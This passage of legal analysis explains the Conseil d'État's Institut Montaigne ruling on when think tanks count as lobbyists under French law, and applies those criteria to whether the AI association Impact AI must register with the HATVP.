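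In *Institut Montaigne* (2024), the Conseil d'État annulled the part of the guidelines that concerned think tanks. The judges held that producing research for publication does not in itself make an organisation a lobbyist, even if it regularly meets officials to present its findings or promote reforms based on them. It must also defend an interest. To decide whether it does, the HATVP must consider how the organisation is financed and governed and the conditions in which it carries out its studies. The judges rejected the challenge to the letters as inadmissible because the letters were only preparatory steps.

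A think tank therefore has to register only if it defends an interest and tries to influence public decisions as a main or regular activity. Under a 2017 decree, it meets the second condition if one of its directors, employees or members spends more than half of their working time approaching officials, or makes at least ten such contacts in twelve months. Only contacts that the organisation initiates to influence a decision count.

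Impact AI might meet the first condition because its members include companies that the AI Act regulates, and these companies have employed some of its officers and contributed to its guide. The HATVP would also need to know who pays for the association's work and who decides what it publishes. The Institut Montaigne ruling might not fully apply, because Impact AI produces practical tools as well as studies.

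The second condition looks harder to meet on the public evidence. The law covers contacts with a minister's staff, so an approach to Vedel in 2022 could have counted if its aim was to influence a decision, but an invitation to speak to companies about a forthcoming law probably did not have that aim. Impact AI's only known contacts with the French government are its approach in December 2020 and the AI Act Day two years later, far fewer than ten in twelve months.
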